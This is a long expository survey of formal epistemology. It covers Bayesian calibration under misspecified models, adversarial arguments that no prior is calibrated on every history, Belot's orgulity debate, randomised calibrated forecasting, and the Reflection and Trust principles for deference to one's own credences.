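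The condition is hard to meet when agents have to predict one another. An agent that considers every opponent a computer could simulate may need more than a computer to work out its own best strategy, in which case the opponents it considers don't include agents like itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of environments that avoids this problem by using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A Bayesian agent that considers every environment in the class has a grain of truth even when there are other equally powerful agents. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), players who meet the condition eventually come close to an equilibrium, in which none can gain much by changing strategy. The same paper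 acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle.

### Checking the model against data

An agent that cannot be sure of having a grain of truth can look for signs that its model is failing. In 1980 the statistician George Box described science as a succession of Bayesian models that scientists test against data and replace when they no longer fit. In a prior predictive check, the agent uses its model to calculate how probable some feature of the data was before the data arrived, and distrusts the model if that probability is very small. The coin-tossing forecaster could count how often the weather repeats. Once her forecasts have settled at 50%, she expects about 50 repeats in 100 pairs of successive days, with a standard deviation of 5, so a count of 90 is eight standard deviations too high.

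The check works only because she chose to count repeats. If she had counted wet days, her model would have passed. Her prior doesn't specify which feature to examine or how improbable a result must be before she gives up the model. Dawid thought Box's general message unavoidable but could find no clear logical principles to settle the details. He also accepted that replacing a prior in this way is incoherent, and that the replacement might be no better calibrated. Kadane objected that a complete prior already fixes the forecaster's response to every possible record, so she has no reason to change her mind when one of them occurs.

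### Tempering

Another remedy is to learn more slowly. In ordinary updating, the agent multiplies its prior credence in a hypothesis θ by the probability of the data if θ is true. In tempered updating, it first raises that probability to a power η, called the learning rate:

new credence in θ ∝ prior credence in θ × P(data | θ)^η.

With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the agent never learns anything. A value in between can help, as in the thermometer example. If the technician sets η to 1/10, her 100 readings count as ten, the standard deviation of her posterior rises to 0.316, and her 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. But to choose 1/10, she has to know how many times the software copied each reading.

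Grünwald and van Ommen tested whether an agent can find a good learning rate from the data. In their main experiment, the agent had to predict a number from up to 50 variables, only four of which mattered. About half the data points followed a linear rule with random noise. In the other half, every variable and the outcome were exactly zero. These points fitted the rule perfectly, but they violated the model's assumption that the noise was equally large everywhere.

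The best hypothesis in the model had the right linear rule and correctly predicted its own average squared error, but ordinary updating was slow to find it. The posterior favoured hypotheses with far too many variables, and the agent's average squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The agent was also overconfident, since its errors were larger than it expected. Recovery took even longer with 100 candidate variables. When the researchers made the noise equal everywhere, so that the model was correct, ordinary updating did very well.

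SafeBayes tries a range of learning rates, going through the data in order for each one. Before each observation, it forms the tempered posterior from the earlier observations. It then calculates the log loss to expect if the agent predicted the observation using a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. SafeBayes picks the learning rate with the lowest total loss. In the experiments, it did far better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong, and only slightly worse in the main experiment when the model was correct.

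The random draw matters because ordinary Bayesian forecasts average over many hypotheses, and an average of bad hypotheses can have a low log loss. Here the averaged forecast had a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though its squared errors were large. Grünwald and van Ommen calculated that the agent's own prior gave such a result a probability below e⁻³⁰, or less than one in ten trillion. They also proved, for a simpler class of models, that a Bayesian expects her posterior to concentrate quickly. If the posterior stays spread out, she has evidence that her model is wrong, so SafeBayes works partly as a predictive check.

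Grünwald and van Ommen got poor results when they tried to learn the learning rate η by the usual Bayesian methods. Those methods judge each η by the log loss of the averaged forecast, which was already low. A smaller η is an improvement only for an agent that cares about another measure, such as squared error, and the prior does not specify which measure the agent should care about. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledged that they had picked the data to cause trouble and that further study is needed to find out whether real data have the same effect.

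Tempering also has little effect on forecasts once there are plenty of data. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that in moderate to large samples, forecasts are nearly the same at any learning rate within a fixed range. For example, after 520 wet days in 1,000, the coin-tossing forecaster gives rain a probability of 52.0%, and with η = 1/10 she would give it 53/102, which is also 52.0%. Tempering would make her less sure of the coin's bias, but her model would still not account for runs of wet days.

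Predictive checks don't always help to choose the learning rate η either. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a 2024 proposal to use one for this purpose and shows that, for the standard linear model with normal errors, the check cannot distinguish one learning rate from another.

### Recent work on calibrating wrong models

Many current methods adjust the width of an agent's intervals to match how much its estimate would vary if someone collected the data again. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) tests this on a model that assumes the wrong spread for the data. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the target 55% of the time, and the proposed method's intervals contained it 92% of the time. This kind of correction uses a standard from outside the prior, which is how often the intervals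 contain the target over repeated samples.

Jewson points out that a single learning rate cannot in general give the posterior the right width for every unknown quantity in a model, so some methods also change its shape. The usual formula for the variation of an estimate also assumes independent observations, so it would not correct the technician's error, because it would treat the copied readings as 100 independent ones.

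Some statisticians make no hypotheses about the unknown quantity and specify only a rule for forecasting the next observation from earlier ones. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) finds that if this rule is wrong, there is still no reason to expect the resulting intervals to be calibrated.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, question whether an agent should become certain of the best hypothesis when every hypothesis is wrong. They cite cosmology, where the standard model's predicted expansion rate for the universe conflicts with measurements. More measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists surer of the model. In their method, the agent weights its hypotheses so that the weighted average of their forecasts fits the data as well as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the prior.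 Ordinary updating instead adjusts the weight of each hypothesis according to how well that hypothesis fits the data by itself.

If an agent considers only the 20% and 80% hypotheses about the fair coin and updates in the ordinary way, it swings back and forth between near-certainty in each. Under the new method, its weights settle at one half each, and it correctly gives heads a probability of 50%. The method guarantees calibration in the long run only if some weighted average of the hypotheses matches the truth. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, no average of 20% and 80% would be high enough. The method also wouldn't help the coin-tossing forecaster with her runs of wet days, because any average of her hypotheses still treats each day as independent of the last.

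The agent also gives up step-by-step learning. A Bayesian can combine yesterday's posterior with today's observation and forget the rest of the data, but this method has no simple rule for doing so. The weights are hard to compute because they appear on both sides of the equation that defines them. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) offers an approximation that is easier to work with.

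Any correction can fail when the model leaves out something important. *Position* (2025) reports simulations in which the true process depends on a variable missing from the model. The target was for 90% of predictive intervals to contain the outcome. When the missing variable had a coefficient of 1, a calibrated method reached the target and the uncorrected one did not. When the coefficient was 3, both fell short, though the calibrated method came closer. Much of its shortfall came from numerical error, because the model gave so little probability to the region where the outcomes fell that the computer could not calculate the correction accurately.

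## Is it rational to be certain of one's own calibration?

A forecaster is entitled to be confident of her calibration if her prior contains a grain of truth, but she usually has no way to check that it does. If some prior produced calibrated forecasts whatever the weather turned out to be, she could use it without checking. Dawid raised this possibility in 1982 and doubted it but could not rule it out.

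### No prior succeeds on every history

Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), ruled it out in a single page. Imagine an adversary who controls the weather and can work out each day's forecast in advance. Whenever the forecast is x, he makes it rain with probability f(x), where f(x) never equals x. One rule that works is

f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is above ½.

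The chance of rain is 80% when the forecaster says 30%, and 30% when she says 70%. If she announces the same x on infinitely many days, the frequency of rain on those days approaches f(x), so she is miscalibrated. Her prior matters to the argument only through the forecasts it produces, so the argument applies to every prior.

A forecaster could escape this particular rule by never repeating a figure and gradually lowering her forecasts towards 50%, where x and 1 − x are almost equal. The adversary can prevent this with a simpler rule, making it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise, so that every forecast misses by at least 50 points. Here is what happens under this rule to the coin-tossing forecaster, who forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n.

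| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 2 | 1/3 | Wet |
| 3 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 4 | 2/5 | Wet |
| 5 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 6 | 3/7 | Wet |

The adversary can defeat the forecaster simply by alternating dry and wet days. Her forecasts approach 50% and half the days are wet, so her overall record looks good. But it never rains when she forecasts 50%, and it always rains when she forecasts a lower chance.

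A coherent forecaster cannot protect herself by giving this history a positive probability in advance. The adversary always picks an outcome she gave a probability of at most ½, so her prior probability for the first n days is at most 1/2ⁿ. For 20 days that is less than one in a million, and for the whole history it is zero. If she adds the hypothesis that wet and dry days alternate, her forecasts change, and so does the adversary's sequence.

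The adversary needs a rule with a sudden jump. Oakes's adversary makes rain certain when the forecast is exactly 50%, and slightly less likely than not when it is 50.001%. If the chance of rain f(x) were a continuous function of the forecast x, then f(x) − x would be zero or more at x = 0 and zero or less at x = 1, so it would equal zero somewhere in between, and there the forecast would match the chance of rain. For example, suppose a traffic office's warnings keep some drivers at home, so that announcing a chance x of a jam makes the real chance 0.9 − 0.6x. If the office announces 56.25%, the real chance is also 56.25%. So the fact that events respond to forecasts does not by itself make calibration impossible.

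### How common is failure?

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecaster fails even a very lenient test on uncountably many histories. The test, high-low calibration, requires only that her average error tend to zero on the days when she says 50% or more, and also on the days when she says less. Suppose the adversary picks the weather to go against her forecast every day except days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when he chooses freely. The free days are too rare to bring both average errors to zero, and infinitely many free choices between wet and dry yield uncountably many histories on which she fails.

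Schervish also found uncountably many histories on which every computable forecaster fails to be calibrated. He concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that these histories are still sparse in one sense, because any computable Bayesian gives the set of them probability zero.

The philosopher Gordon Belot answered Dawid in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, using a notion of size from topology. A set of histories is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that no history in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is the union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible and call a property typical if the histories that lack it form a meagre set.

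A meagre set need not have probability zero. In tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads tends to ½ with probability one, yet the histories in which it does so form a meagre set. For any N, the set of histories in which the proportion stays between 40% and 60% from toss N onwards is nowhere dense, because whatever has happened so far, a long enough run of heads takes the history out of the set. There are only countably many of these sets, and every history in which the proportion tends to ½ belongs to at least one of them. A meagre set of points on a line can likewise have positive length. Suppose we remove a gap of length 1/4 from the middle of an interval of length 1, then a gap from the middle of each remaining piece, with total length 1/8, then gaps with total length 1/16, and so on. The points that remain have total length ½, but they contain no interval and form a meagre set.

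Belot's proof uses the Banach-Mazur game. Two players take turns adding as many days as they like to a weather history. Player 1 wins if the forecaster is high-low calibrated on the infinite history that results, and Player 2 wins otherwise. By a theorem about this game, the set of histories on which the forecaster is calibrated is meagre if and only if Player 2 has a winning strategy.

Player 2 can win with the blunt rule of choosing rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. On each turn, she continues until the average error is at least 25 points on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days. This is always possible because each day she adds has an error of at least 50 points, and the errors within each group are in the same direction. If the record contains 1,000 low-forecast days with an average error of zero, for example, another 1,000 low-forecast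 days are enough. Player 1 may bring the average back toward zero on his next turn, but Player 2 can then push an average back to 25 points. At least one of the two averages therefore reaches 25 points infinitely often and cannot tend to zero.

So each forecaster fails on typical histories, meaning all histories outside some meagre set. There are only countably many computable forecasters, and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so every computable forecaster fails on the same typical histories.

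### The charge of arrogance

Dawid had already worried about this kind of certainty. He wanted a theory of rationality to include Cromwell's rule, which is to give no live possibility a probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule needs an exception, because a dart must hit some exact point on the board, and a person cannot give every point a positive probability. Dawid therefore allowed a probability of zero for possibilities that one can safely ignore, such as the dart hitting a point named beforehand.

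A coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. She must even regard a bet as fair if it pays her nothing when she is calibrated and costs her $100 when she is not. Dawid did not think miscalibration could reasonably be given probability zero, since forecasters are rarely well calibrated in practice. He wrote that this had shaken his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence. He thought a forecaster should treat her own probabilities as doctors treat a diagnostic computer program, using them only while they seem to be working.

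In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot turned the worry into an argument against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) The argument can be applied to calibration.

1. A coherent forecaster who conditionalises must give probability zero to the set of histories on which she fails to be calibrated.
2. Those histories are typical, and she can know that they are.
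3. A reasonable person who knows this may leave some chance that she will meet one of them.
4. Bayesianism therefore forbids an opinion that a reasonable person may hold.

Most of Belot's paper is about learning the truth rather than calibration. His example is an astronomer who records, every second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre. She wants to know whether the infinite record is periodic, which no finite part of it can settle. Belot calls her open-minded if, after any finite record, some further data would raise her credence in periodicity to at least ½ and other data would lower it below ½. An adversary who chose the data could then make her keep changing her mind forever. Belot proves that typical infinite records also have this effect, although she is certain that she will settle on the truth.

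Belot acknowledges that other methods of guessing also fail on typical histories, but he objects that a Bayesian must be certain she will not fail.

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), doubts that one should always be open-minded in Belot's sense. Someone might believe a coin has a fixed bias, and give positive probability to every rational value of the bias and none to the irrational values. After one head and one tail, she knows the coin is neither two-headed nor two-tailed, and becomes certain that the tosses will never settle into all heads or all tails. Her certainty seems reasonable. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) observes that Belot's critics have mostly accepted open-mindedness and attacked his other assumptions. The argument about calibration does not depend on open-mindedness, because every prior, open-minded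 or not, fails on typical histories.

### Does topology tell us what to believe?

Belot's third premise assumes that a set's topological size bears on how much credence it deserves. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) attacked this assumption in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. They took Belot to require that nobody give probability one to a meagre set. That would forbid a person to treat a coin as fair, since she would then be certain that the proportion of heads tends to ½, and the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set. A stricter rule, which gives every meagre set probability zero, is worse, because everyone would have to be certain that the proportion of wet days swings forever between values near 0% and values near 100%. Cisewski and colleagues showed that this happens in a typical history. In the Banach-Mazur game, Player 2 can bring it about by adding a very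 long wet spell and then a far longer dry one on every turn.

Nielsen and Stewart reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) that Belot never required such opinions. He claimed only that a person is sometimes allowed to give positive probability to failing on a typical history. They compare this with an argument by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. De Finetti said only that a theory of rationality should let someone think the lottery fair, not that everyone must think so.

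This restatement handles the coin example, but it does not explain why topological typicality should make doubt reasonable. Huttegger points out that topology is about closeness and limits, while probability is about rational belief, so there is no general reason for one to constrain the other. Nielsen and Stewart are somewhat sympathetic and say the argument needs an account of when confidence should follow typicality. Without one, the swings between 0% and 100% count against Belot's third premise, because when a forecaster learns that she fails on typical histories, she is learning about histories she already had good reason to think would not occur.

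### Finite records

Huttegger also questions whether anyone could discover that a forecaster is on a history where she fails, since nobody observes infinitely many days. If she gave every finite record a positive probability, then any record so far has some continuations that lead to failure and others that lead to success. If a record had only failing continuations, she would have given failure a positive probability, which coherence rules out. So no finite amount of data could show her that she is on a failing history.

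He makes this precise with a framework that Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1948, which treats two events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. Because a single infinite history usually has probability zero, as does the whole set of failures, neither appears in the theory. Huttegger admits that this may seem to hide the failures, but he argues that the framework removes only distinctions that finite observation could never draw. A critic can still object that the forecaster's own prior determines which sets have probability zero, and that Belot is questioning that prior.

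Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, later accepted that standard probability theory cannot adequately express the idea that some hypotheses may always be beyond the reach of finite evidence. He proposed a theory that uses infinitely small numbers, in which a reasoner can give an ordinary positive probability to never learning the truth about some of these hypotheses.

Kadane defended being certain of one's own long-run calibration. He did not find it unreasonable to believe that, in the infinitely distant future, he would have learned all he could about the next day's rain, apart from some irreducible chance. He added that no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict a claim about a limit.

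But a coherent forecaster with feedback is almost as confident of her calibration over a long finite record as over an infinite one. Her probability that she will say 70% on 10,000 days and see rain on fewer than 60% of them is at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁸⁶, yet gaps that large are common among real forecasters. Dawid's worry does not depend on infinite histories, so neither Huttegger nor Kadane removes it.

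### Giving up countable additivity

The first of Belot's premises depends on countable additivity, Dawid's assumption that probabilities add up over infinite lists of exclusive possibilities. De Finetti accepted this only for finite lists, because countable additivity rules out a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. If every ticket had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if every ticket had probability zero, the total would be zero, although some ticket must win. Someone who requires only finite additivity can give each ticket probability zero and still give probability one to some ticket winning.

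In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) argues that Belot's charge has no force against Bayesians who follow de Finetti. These Bayesians can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth, and Elga gives an example of a coherent agent who is certain that hers will not. Nielsen and Stewart go further and prove that anyone can keep all her probabilities for finite records and extend them to infinite histories so that every typical property has probability one.

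Nielsen and Stewart's result means that two forecasters can assign the same probabilities to every finite record, and so make the same forecast every day, yet disagree about whether they will be calibrated in the long run. If one accepts countable additivity, she is certain that she will be, while the other can extend her probabilities in Nielsen and Stewart's way and be certain that she will not be. Both still give the same tiny probability to rain on fewer than 60% of 10,000 days for which they forecast a 70% chance, and they would accept the same bets on anything that either will live to observe. The second forecaster's humility therefore answers Belot, who asked about infinite histories, but it does not resolve Dawid's concern.

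In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) deny that this is humility. Their objection concerns what happens when learning fails. A reasoner's credence might swing forever or converge to certainty in a falsehood, which they call deception. A deceived reasoner can't tell that anything is wrong, because certainty in a falsehood feels the same as certainty in a truth.

One example combines two opinions about the weather. The first is countably additive and gives probability zero to endless swings between 0% and 100%. The second is only finitely additive and gives these swings probability one because they are typical. It also gives probability one to each finite stretch of one particular history, but probability zero to the whole history. A forecaster who mixes the two opinions equally starts with credence ½ in the swings. She is certain that the weather will eventually depart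 from the special history. When it does, she drops the second opinion, and her credence in the swings falls to zero for good. She therefore starts with credence ½ that she will become certain there are no endless swings when in fact there are.

The forecaster who keeps her finite probabilities and gives every typical property probability one is no better off. She is certain from the start that the frequency of rain will swing between extremes, and no record can change her mind. If she mixes that opinion equally with its countably additive counterpart, her credence in the swings stays at ½ whatever she observes, because both opinions give every finite record the same probability. Finite additivity lets a forecaster coherently doubt what will happen in the long run, but in these examples no evidence can strengthen or weaken her doubt.

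### A forecaster who randomises

Oakes's adversary wins because he knows the forecast before he chooses the weather. Foster and Vohra's procedure, from *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), lets the forecaster hide it. Each day she sets the odds for a random draw among several forecasts. The adversary may know the odds and everything that has happened so far, but he must choose the weather before the draw. Foster and Vohra proved that, whatever he does, she can then guarantee that her calibration error will eventually become as small as she likes, with probability as close to one as she likes.

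The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an adversary. The game lasts a fixed number of days, forecasts must be whole percentages, and the forecaster's calibration error is her loss and the adversary's gain. If he had to reveal his strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, she could work out the real chance of rain each day and announce it to the nearest percentage. Over enough days, luck would average out and her error would be small. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in a finite game of this kind, the result each player can guarantee on average does not depend on who has to reveal a randomised strategy first. The forecaster must therefore have a single randomised strategy that guarantees an equally small error, on average, against every adversary.

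Hart's proof shows that a strategy exists but does not describe one. Foster published a simple strategy in 1999. The forecaster divides the scale into bands, such as 40–50% and 50–60%, and announces the midpoint of a band. If there is a band she has not used, or one whose past frequency of rain lies inside it, she uses that band. Otherwise every band has had too much rain or too little. The lowest band cannot have had too little, and the highest cannot have had too much, so somewhere a band with too much rain lies just below a band with too little. She picks one of these two bands at random.

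To set the odds, she compares both bands with the edge they share, 50%. Suppose the days marked 45% have had 6 more wet days than a 50% rate would give, and the days marked 55% have had 3 fewer. Their tallies are then 6 and −3, and the squares add up to 45. She says 45% with probability 1/3 and 55% with probability 2/3. Rain would raise the chosen band's tally by 0.5, and a dry day would lower it by 0.5. The expected total of the squares is 45.25 either way, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. If the total grew by a quarter each day, it would reach about 2,500 after 10,000 days. No tally could then exceed 50 days, the square root of that total, which is 0.5% of the record.

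The random draw works because the adversary can no longer tell which of two figures on either side of 50% the forecaster will announce. He could defeat a fixed forecast by responding differently to the two, however close together they were. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) needs no randomness because it rules out such abrupt changes in response. In it, a gambler tests the forecaster by trading tickets that pay $1 if it rains, at a price equal to her forecast. He must say beforehand how many he would buy or sell at each price, and this number must change continuously with the price. If he would buy at every price, she says 100%, and he pays $1 for a ticket that can never return more. If he would sell at every price, she says 0%, and he gets nothing for his tickets. Otherwise there is a price at which he would neither buy nor sell, and she announces that. He never makes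 a profit, so she passes any calibration test that such a gambler could apply. This does not contradict Oakes, because the continuity requirement excludes tests with a sharp boundary at 50%.

Foster's forecaster knows nothing about the weather except her own past forecasts and what followed them. When she picks at random between forecasts of 45% and 55%, neither has to be her credence in rain. Her guarantee of calibration comes from a theorem about her forecasting procedure, so unlike Dawid's forecaster, she does not have to trust a model of the world. But the theorem guarantees only calibration, and nothing in the procedure would lead her to notice that wet and dry days alternate.

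## When should an agent defer to its own beliefs?

A forecaster who expects to be calibrated has a reason to rely on forecasts she has not yet made. If she somehow learned tonight that tomorrow she will give a 70% chance of rain at the weekend, she should give it a 70% chance now. This is the Reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Write P for an agent's present credences and Pₜ(A) for the credence she will have in a claim A at a later time t. Reflection requires

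P(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x.

### Where Reflection comes from

Suppose an agent has a list of exclusive possibilities, E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Such a list is called a partition, and its members are called cells. She is certain that she will learn only which cell is true, forget nothing, and conditionalise on what she learns. She also knows her present conditional credences, so she can work out that if Eᵢ is true, her later credence in A will be P(A | Eᵢ).

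If she supposes that her later credence in A will be x, she supposes only that the true cell is one where P(A | Eᵢ) = x. Her credence in A given each of these cells is x, so her credence in A given that one of them is true is also x. This is the one-line calibration result again, with her later credence as the forecast.

A person has credence 0.2 that there will be steady rain tomorrow, and she will learn only whether the day is dry. If her credence later became 0.4, that would mean the day is not dry. Her current credence in steady rain, on the supposition that the day is not dry, is already 0.4.

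Van Fraassen first defended Reflection with a betting argument. A boy who trades three marbles for one block today, and knows that next year he will trade nine blocks to get them back, can foresee a loss of eight blocks. By the time of *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995), he no longer wanted to rest his case on bets, and he wanted a principle that also applied to people whose opinions are vague or who do not conditionalise. His general version requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold later. Suppose that at 6 p.m. a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50%, but her written procedure for using overnight data is certain to lower that figure below 20% by 8 a.m. Anyone who had read the procedure would disregard the evening forecast.

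### Drugs and forgetting

David Christensen objected to Reflection with a case in which a person is certain that a drink containing a psychedelic drug will soon make her 99% sure that she can fly. Reflection would require her to be 99% sure of it now. The assumption that she will conditionalise fails here, because the drug will change her credence without giving her evidence about flying. The same assumption fails for Ulysses, who expects that when he hears the Sirens he will think it a good idea to steer towards the rocks.

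William Talbott's counterexample involves only ordinary forgetting. A person is sure that she ate a croissant this morning. In a year she will have forgotten, and if she remembers eating croissants about one morning in ten, her credence that she ate one on this particular morning will be 10%. Reflection would require her to lower her credence to 10% today. The case violates the assumption that she will forget nothing. Her later credence will be reasonable given what she remembers then, but she knows more now.

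Van Fraassen replied that opinions produced by a drug are not genuinely the person's own, so Reflection does not cover them, just as it does not cover the time after her death. He thought that as long as she is in control of her thinking, she should commit to changing her mind only for good reasons, and not merely predict what she will believe. He suggested that in a year she should have an opinion about how often she ate croissants but none about any particular day. Having no opinion about a day counts as a completely vague opinion, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and so satisfies the general version of Reflection. His suggestion is hard to accept, because a person who remembers eating croissants one morning in ten has a good reason to bet on a given morning at those odds.

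Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting Reflection to changes of mind that the agent herself considers reasonable. This excludes changes caused by the drug, but ordinary forgetting is not unreasonable, so the restriction must also require her to keep her evidence. Spohn (2023) says it is now well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

### Doubting one's present credences

Reflection also has a version for present credences, P(A | P(A) = x) = x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this version follows from coherence if the agent knows exactly what her credences are. If she is certain that her credence in A is 0.7, supposing that it is 0.7 adds nothing to what she knows. A coherent agent who is slightly unsure of her own credences nearly satisfies the principle.

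Someone can know exactly what her credences are and still doubt that they are what they should be. In *Evidence*, Dorst gives the example of a person who looks at two spoons and is 70% confident that the top one is longer. She may wonder whether what she sees instead supports 60% or 80%. Dorst assumes that a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence in each claim, the right credence, and argues that it is often rational to be unsure what it is. Suppose an equally competent colleague with the same evidence is less confident. If the first person were certain that 70% was right, she could dismiss her colleague's opinion as a mistake. The disagreement gives her a reason to lower her confidence only if she thinks 70% might be wrong.

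If R stands for the right credences, whatever they are, the matching form of Reflection is P(A | R(A) = x) = x. Dorst argues that an agent who satisfies it can never think it possible that the right credences leave any doubt about which credences are right. Suppose she thinks that some set of credences, ρ, may be the right one. Given that ρ is right, she must be certain that ρ is right. She can match ρ on that claim only if ρ also gives it credence 1. Dov Samet proved a similar result in 1997.

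Dorst (2016), in an earlier draft of *Evidence*, uses a story about three engineers to explain what goes wrong. They share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe, and at least one of them has the right credence. Lois says 50%, Mil 70% and Hiedi 90%. They disagree only about whether the controls handle smoothly. Mil is inclined to think they do not, but she has raised her credence to 70% out of respect for Hiedi, who is sure that they do. If Mil now learns that 70% was right, she also learns that Hiedi was wrong, which she did not know when she settled on 70%, so her credence should fall to 60%.

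### New Reflection and the unmarked clock

Adam Elga repaired Reflection in 2013 by taking this information into account. His New Reflection principle is

P(A | R = ρ) = ρ(A | R = ρ).

When the agent supposes that ρ is right, it should give A the credence that ρ gives A on the same supposition. This rule lets Mil move from 70% to 60%.

Dorst accepts New Reflection but thinks it is too weak, because it allows an agent to think that the right credences reliably favor falsehoods. His example is a clock with no numerals and a single hand, which points at random to one of 12 positions. On one description of the case, someone who glances quickly at the clock should be certain that the hand is within one position of where it actually is, and should give each of those three positions a credence of 1/3. If the hand is at 2, the right credences are split among 1, 2 and 3, so they make an odd number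 2/3 likely although the actual number is even. If the hand is at 3, they make an even number 2/3 likely although the actual number is odd, and the same pattern holds at every other position.

New Reflection holds in this case because anyone who learned which credences were right would know where the hand was. But a person who accepted the description of the case would also know that the right credences always favour the wrong answer about whether the hand's position is odd or even.

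### The Trust principle

Dorst's remedy is to apply Reflection's idea only to lower limits. The Trust principle is that one's credence in a claim, given that the right credence in it is at least t, should be at least t:

P(A | R(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The principle also applies to the negation of A, so if the right credence in A is at most t, one's own should be at most t. Dorst's full principle extends this to credences conditional on any further claim.

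A lower limit is used because, if the right credences tend to be higher for truths than for falsehoods, learning that the right credence in A is at least 0.7 can never count against A. Learning that it is exactly 0.7 can count against A, as Mil discovered, because this also rules out higher values.

Suppose there are only two possible worlds, with these right credences:

| Actual world | Right credence in being in world 1 | Right credence in being in world 2 |
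|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| World 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In both worlds, an agent with the right credences is unsure which credences are right. To test Trust, consider the claim that she is in world 1. If t is 0.4 or less, she already knows that the right credence in this claim is at least t, so learning it leaves her own credence at 0.9 in world 1 or 0.4 in world 2, both at least t. If t is above 0.4 and no more than 0.9, the right credence is at least t only in world 1, so learning this raises her credence to 1. If t is above 0.9, the right credence is below t in both worlds. The same reasoning applies to the claim that she is in world 2, so Trust holds in both worlds.

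Reflection fails in both cases. If she learns that the right credence in being in world 1 is 0.9, she can tell that she is in world 1, so her credence should be 1. If she learns that it is 0.4, her credence should be 0.

If we swap the two rows, so that the right credence in world 1 is 0.4 if she is in world 1 and 0.9 if she is in world 2, New Reflection still holds but Trust does not. If she learned that the right credence was at least 0.9, she would now know that she is in world 2, and her credence in world 1 would fall to 0.

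Trust also limits how far an agent's credence in a claim can differ from what she thinks it should be. If she is 90% confident that the right credence is at least 0.9, her own must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If her credence is 0.1, she can be at most 1/9 (about 11%) confident that the right credence is at least 0.9. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, satisfy a related principle about the probabilities they will assign later.

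### Is free evidence worth having?

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an agent should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. She can still choose the option she would choose now, and she will switch only if another looks better after she sees the evidence. Suppose a ticket costs $3 and pays $10 if there is steady rain tomorrow. With credence 0.2 in steady rain, she values the ticket at $2 and declines it. If she can first find out whether the day will be dry, there is a 50% chance that it won't be and her credence will rise to 0.4. The ticket will then be worth $4 to her and she will buy it for an expected gain of $1, so waiting is worth 50 cents.

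Dorst points out that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain which credences her evidence supports. The clock example shows why this assumption matters. Before the agent glances at the clock, an even-money bet of $1 on an odd number has an expected gain of zero. Afterwards, if she bets according to the right credences, she is certain to choose the wrong side and lose $1, so she would do better not to look.

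Dorst therefore turns Good's theorem into a requirement he calls Value. In any decision, an agent should expect to do at least as well by following the right credences, whatever they are, as by taking any particular option. He proves that Value implies Trust. He also proves that Trust implies Value in models where the agent is unsure which credences are right only because it is unsure what the evidence is, and he conjectured that it does in general.

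*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which an agent defers to an expert without knowing the expert's exact credences. The expert could be a person, the objective chances or the agent's own evidence. The agent must decide whether to accept a bet whose payoff depends on which of three cases holds.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Expected payoff |
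|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | $29 | −$3 | −$13 | |
| Expert's credences in case 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% | $6.90 |
| Expert's credences in case 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% | $0.30 |
| Expert's credences in case 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | $0.60 |
| Agent's credences | 17% | 56% | 27% | −$0.26 |

The agent satisfies Trust towards this expert. But she knows the expert would accept the bet in every case, and she expects to lose 26 cents on it, so she would rather decide for herself.

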